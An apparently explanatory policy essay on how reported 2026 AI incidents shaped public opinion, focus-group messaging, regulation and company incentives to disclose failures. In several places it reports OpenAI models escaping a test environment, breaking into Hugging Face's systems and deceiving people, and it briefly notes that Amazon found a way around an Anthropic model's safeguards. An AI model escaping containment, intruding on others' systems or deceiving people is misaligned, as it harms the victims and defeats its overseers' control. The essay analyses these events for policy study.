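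Both scripts argued for government safety rules and said that AI could cause a catastrophe. The July script relied on warnings from three heads of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of OpenAI's models escaping from their test environment, breaking into another organisation's systems and deceiving people. Most participants had never heard of the incident, which OpenAI had announced more than three weeks earlier, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that participants who might have dismissed talk of future catastrophe as fear-mongering now found it plausible.

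This is some of the best evidence on what people feel when they learn of a trial and its failure at the same time. It fits Slovic's idea of signal value, because the participants took one break-in as a sign of what AI might do next. However, Engagious was not studying secrecy and had no comparison group that already knew about the tests, so the participants may have been horrified by the machine, by the company that lost control of it, or by finding out so late.

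Engagious changed more than the story between rounds. In the new script, the firm admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Either change could have made the whole script more believable. Participants also began to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the firm suspects that its reference to films encouraged them.

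Engagious does not give the size of the groups, but focus groups are usually small. If each round included 20 conservatives and 10 of them took the danger seriously in July, about 17 would have to do so in August before chance became an unlikely explanation for the increase. Members of a focus group also hear one another's reactions, so their answers are less independent than those of people interviewed separately.

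The firm was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules. It also tested a script from the opposing, optimistic side, but acknowledged that this script was full of weak arguments. Participants therefore never heard a good reply, such as the argument that the damage at Hugging Face was limited and that OpenAI had since fixed the weaknesses.

In July, before the incident, the participants already backed six specific regulatory measures, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The story seems to have given them a reason to take the worst risks seriously, and after hearing the August script the conservatives were grudgingly willing to accept government regulation. They still preferred particular measures to "more regulation" in general.

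A proper experiment would randomly assign people in one large sample to hear either the executives' warnings or the Hugging Face story, and keep the rest of the script the same. Another version, in which OpenAI had announced its tests beforehand, would also show how much of people's horror came from not having known about them.

### How an accident can lead to a law

Political scientists have studied why some accidents produce laws and others do not. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland developed the idea of a focusing event, a sudden and fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. It affects a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of it at nearly the same time. The timing matters because officials and industries that hear first can prepare a defence or keep the problem off the agenda. After a focusing event, groups that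 have long wanted change find it easier to get a hearing. For example, Congress argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade, then passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska.

John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) shaped Birkland's work, argued that a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics have to come together to produce a law, so attention alone is not enough. This fits the thalidomide case, in which Senator Kefauver already had a drug bill when the news broke.

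People who work on AI safety call an incident a "warning shot" if it does limited harm but shows that a much worse one could follow. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, quote Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, who used the phrase to describe the Hugging Face break-in. Some experts had told them that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would push governments to act. The comparison fits in one way, since the reactor accident probably killed nobody but still led to tighter regulation.

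The break-in was sudden, suggested greater dangers and had an identifiable victim, so it meets most of Birkland's conditions. It fell short on timing, because the public hardly noticed. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Connor Leahy of Control AI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligent AI, said that people in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". In mid-August most of Engagious' participants had still not heard of the break-in. If they were typical, officials faced pressure from specialists and campaigners but little from voters.

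Governments also cannot tell from a warning shot alone which rule to write, and the people Kahn and Forlini interviewed drew different lessons from this one. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model for its defence because American models refused its requests, which looked too much like attacks. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, therefore wanted models without such restrictions. Robert Trager of Oxford University thought governments were more likely to restrict open models with strong hacking skills, and would then owe some protection to the people left without these models for defence. Others wanted better containment, or passwords that thieves cannot reuse. Wallich pointed out that most existing AI regulation does not cover models used inside the companies that build them, and the intrusion began inside such a company.

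### What officials and companies did by December

The US government had taken its most forceful step before OpenAI's announcement. In early June, Trump issued an order inviting AI companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, but it ruled out using this to create a mandatory licence. Later that week, the government put export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone, and the government lifted the controls two weeks later. Officials were alarmed by what the models could do and acted without waiting for an accident.

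After July, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, was among the first to demand new federal law. He called for mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents, and international cooperation. Lange reported that by September 22 there had been little federal action and the House was in recess until November. Trump opposed slowing development because China might gain an advantage, but the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems. In December, the European Commission was still preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

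In Kingdon's terms, the United States had a problem and some ready proposals but lacked the political conditions to act on them. Five months is also a short time for Congress to act. It took about three months to pass a law after the thalidomide story, when it already had a bill in hand, but well over a year after the Exxon Valdez spill. The members elected in November do not take their seats until January 2027, so it is too early to say that the incidents failed as a warning shot.

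Companies moved faster, mostly by changing their own practices, such as cutting tests off from the internet. In July neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face asked for more regulation, but by September leaders of major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and greater oversight. The incidents are one of several possible reasons for the change, as is the rapid improvement of the models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, had told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in might not prompt regulation by itself but came soon after an Anthropic model had alarmed officials by finding weaknesses in widely used software. On this view, a series of incidents could lead to regulation without any single accident having the effect of Three Mile Island.

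### Whether candour pays

People who want strict rules have good reason to welcome disclosures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Before July, critics dismissed their forecasts as science fiction. The disclosures gave them an incident that the victim had confirmed, and the conservatives in Engagious' groups who had shrugged off executives' warnings took it seriously. Regulators also need to know how tests have gone wrong to write sensible rules for containing them.

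The opposite worry is that candour harms the company that practises it and teaches others to keep quiet. Jake Williams, a security researcher, asked Kahn and Forlini why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again, and called it a "total loss of trust moment". Anthropic reported incidents that most victims had not noticed, but the European Commission showed it no visible leniency in return. Candour may also fail to persuade people that a company is sincere. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to obtain rules that would hold back smaller rivals. Others think companies describe their models as dangerous to advertise how powerful they are.

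These complaints are hard to reconcile, because a disclosure that is effective advertising cannot also be a heavy punishment, at least with the same audience. Investors might be impressed by a model that can break into a company, while security staff are appalled. Williams's complaint was also about OpenAI's control of its laboratory, which would have been just as poor if a journalist had revealed the break-in. The penalty for candour is the extra harm a company suffers by disclosing an incident it could have kept secret. Nobody can observe that directly, because incidents that companies successfully keep secret do not appear in the record.

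Most of the public knows too little about individual AI companies to reward or punish them. In Navigator's October survey, 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Altman, who runs OpenAI, and 83% with Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The companies may be better known than their leaders, but any credit for candour probably has to come from regulators, business customers and journalists.

Rules could change companies' incentive to hide faults. Suppose again that a company loses one unit of trust by announcing a fault and two if someone exposes it, and that outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering a particular incident. A company that stays silent then loses 0.1 units on average, a tenth of what it would lose by announcing the fault. A regulator that relied on fines alone would need a fine for concealment equivalent to 18 units of trust to make honesty as good a choice as silence. If inspectors read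 the companies' test records and found 40% of hidden incidents, a fine equivalent to half a unit would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a duty to report incidents will do little unless somebody checks.

A legal duty to report would also weaken the charge of fear-mongering, because it is harder to accuse a company of advertising when the law requires its reports.

### Distrust of companies and support for rules

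Falling trust in AI companies would hurt the companies but would not necessarily harm the safety agenda. People who trust a company to check its own systems have little reason to want an outside inspector. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, so at least 60% held both views.

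Several trends point the same way, though most of them began before July or cannot be dated precisely enough to credit the incidents.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026)) | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (summer 2026) |
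| Have used a major AI tool (Rutgers) | 50% (late 2024) | 72% (summer 2026) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |

Acceptance, in the sense of willingness to use AI, rose while anger grew and trust in businesses slipped. A company that tracked only its number of users would have seen no backlash. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, explained that people use AI because it is useful, convenient or expected of them, and that using a tool is different from trusting it fully. Almost half of those who used AI every day were worried about it.

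Distrust can also hold back the safety agenda when people distrust those who would enforce the rules. Trust in the government to regulate AI was even lower than trust in companies to develop it. Some liberals in Engagious' groups expected companies to flout new rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" In Navigator's October survey, 44% of Americans trusted neither party on AI or were unsure which to trust.

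Rules that make information public may suffer less from this problem, because people can check the information without relying entirely on a company or an agency. That might be one reason requiring companies to publish their safety tests was nine points more popular in June than letting the government block a model, although the difference could equally reflect a dislike of bans.
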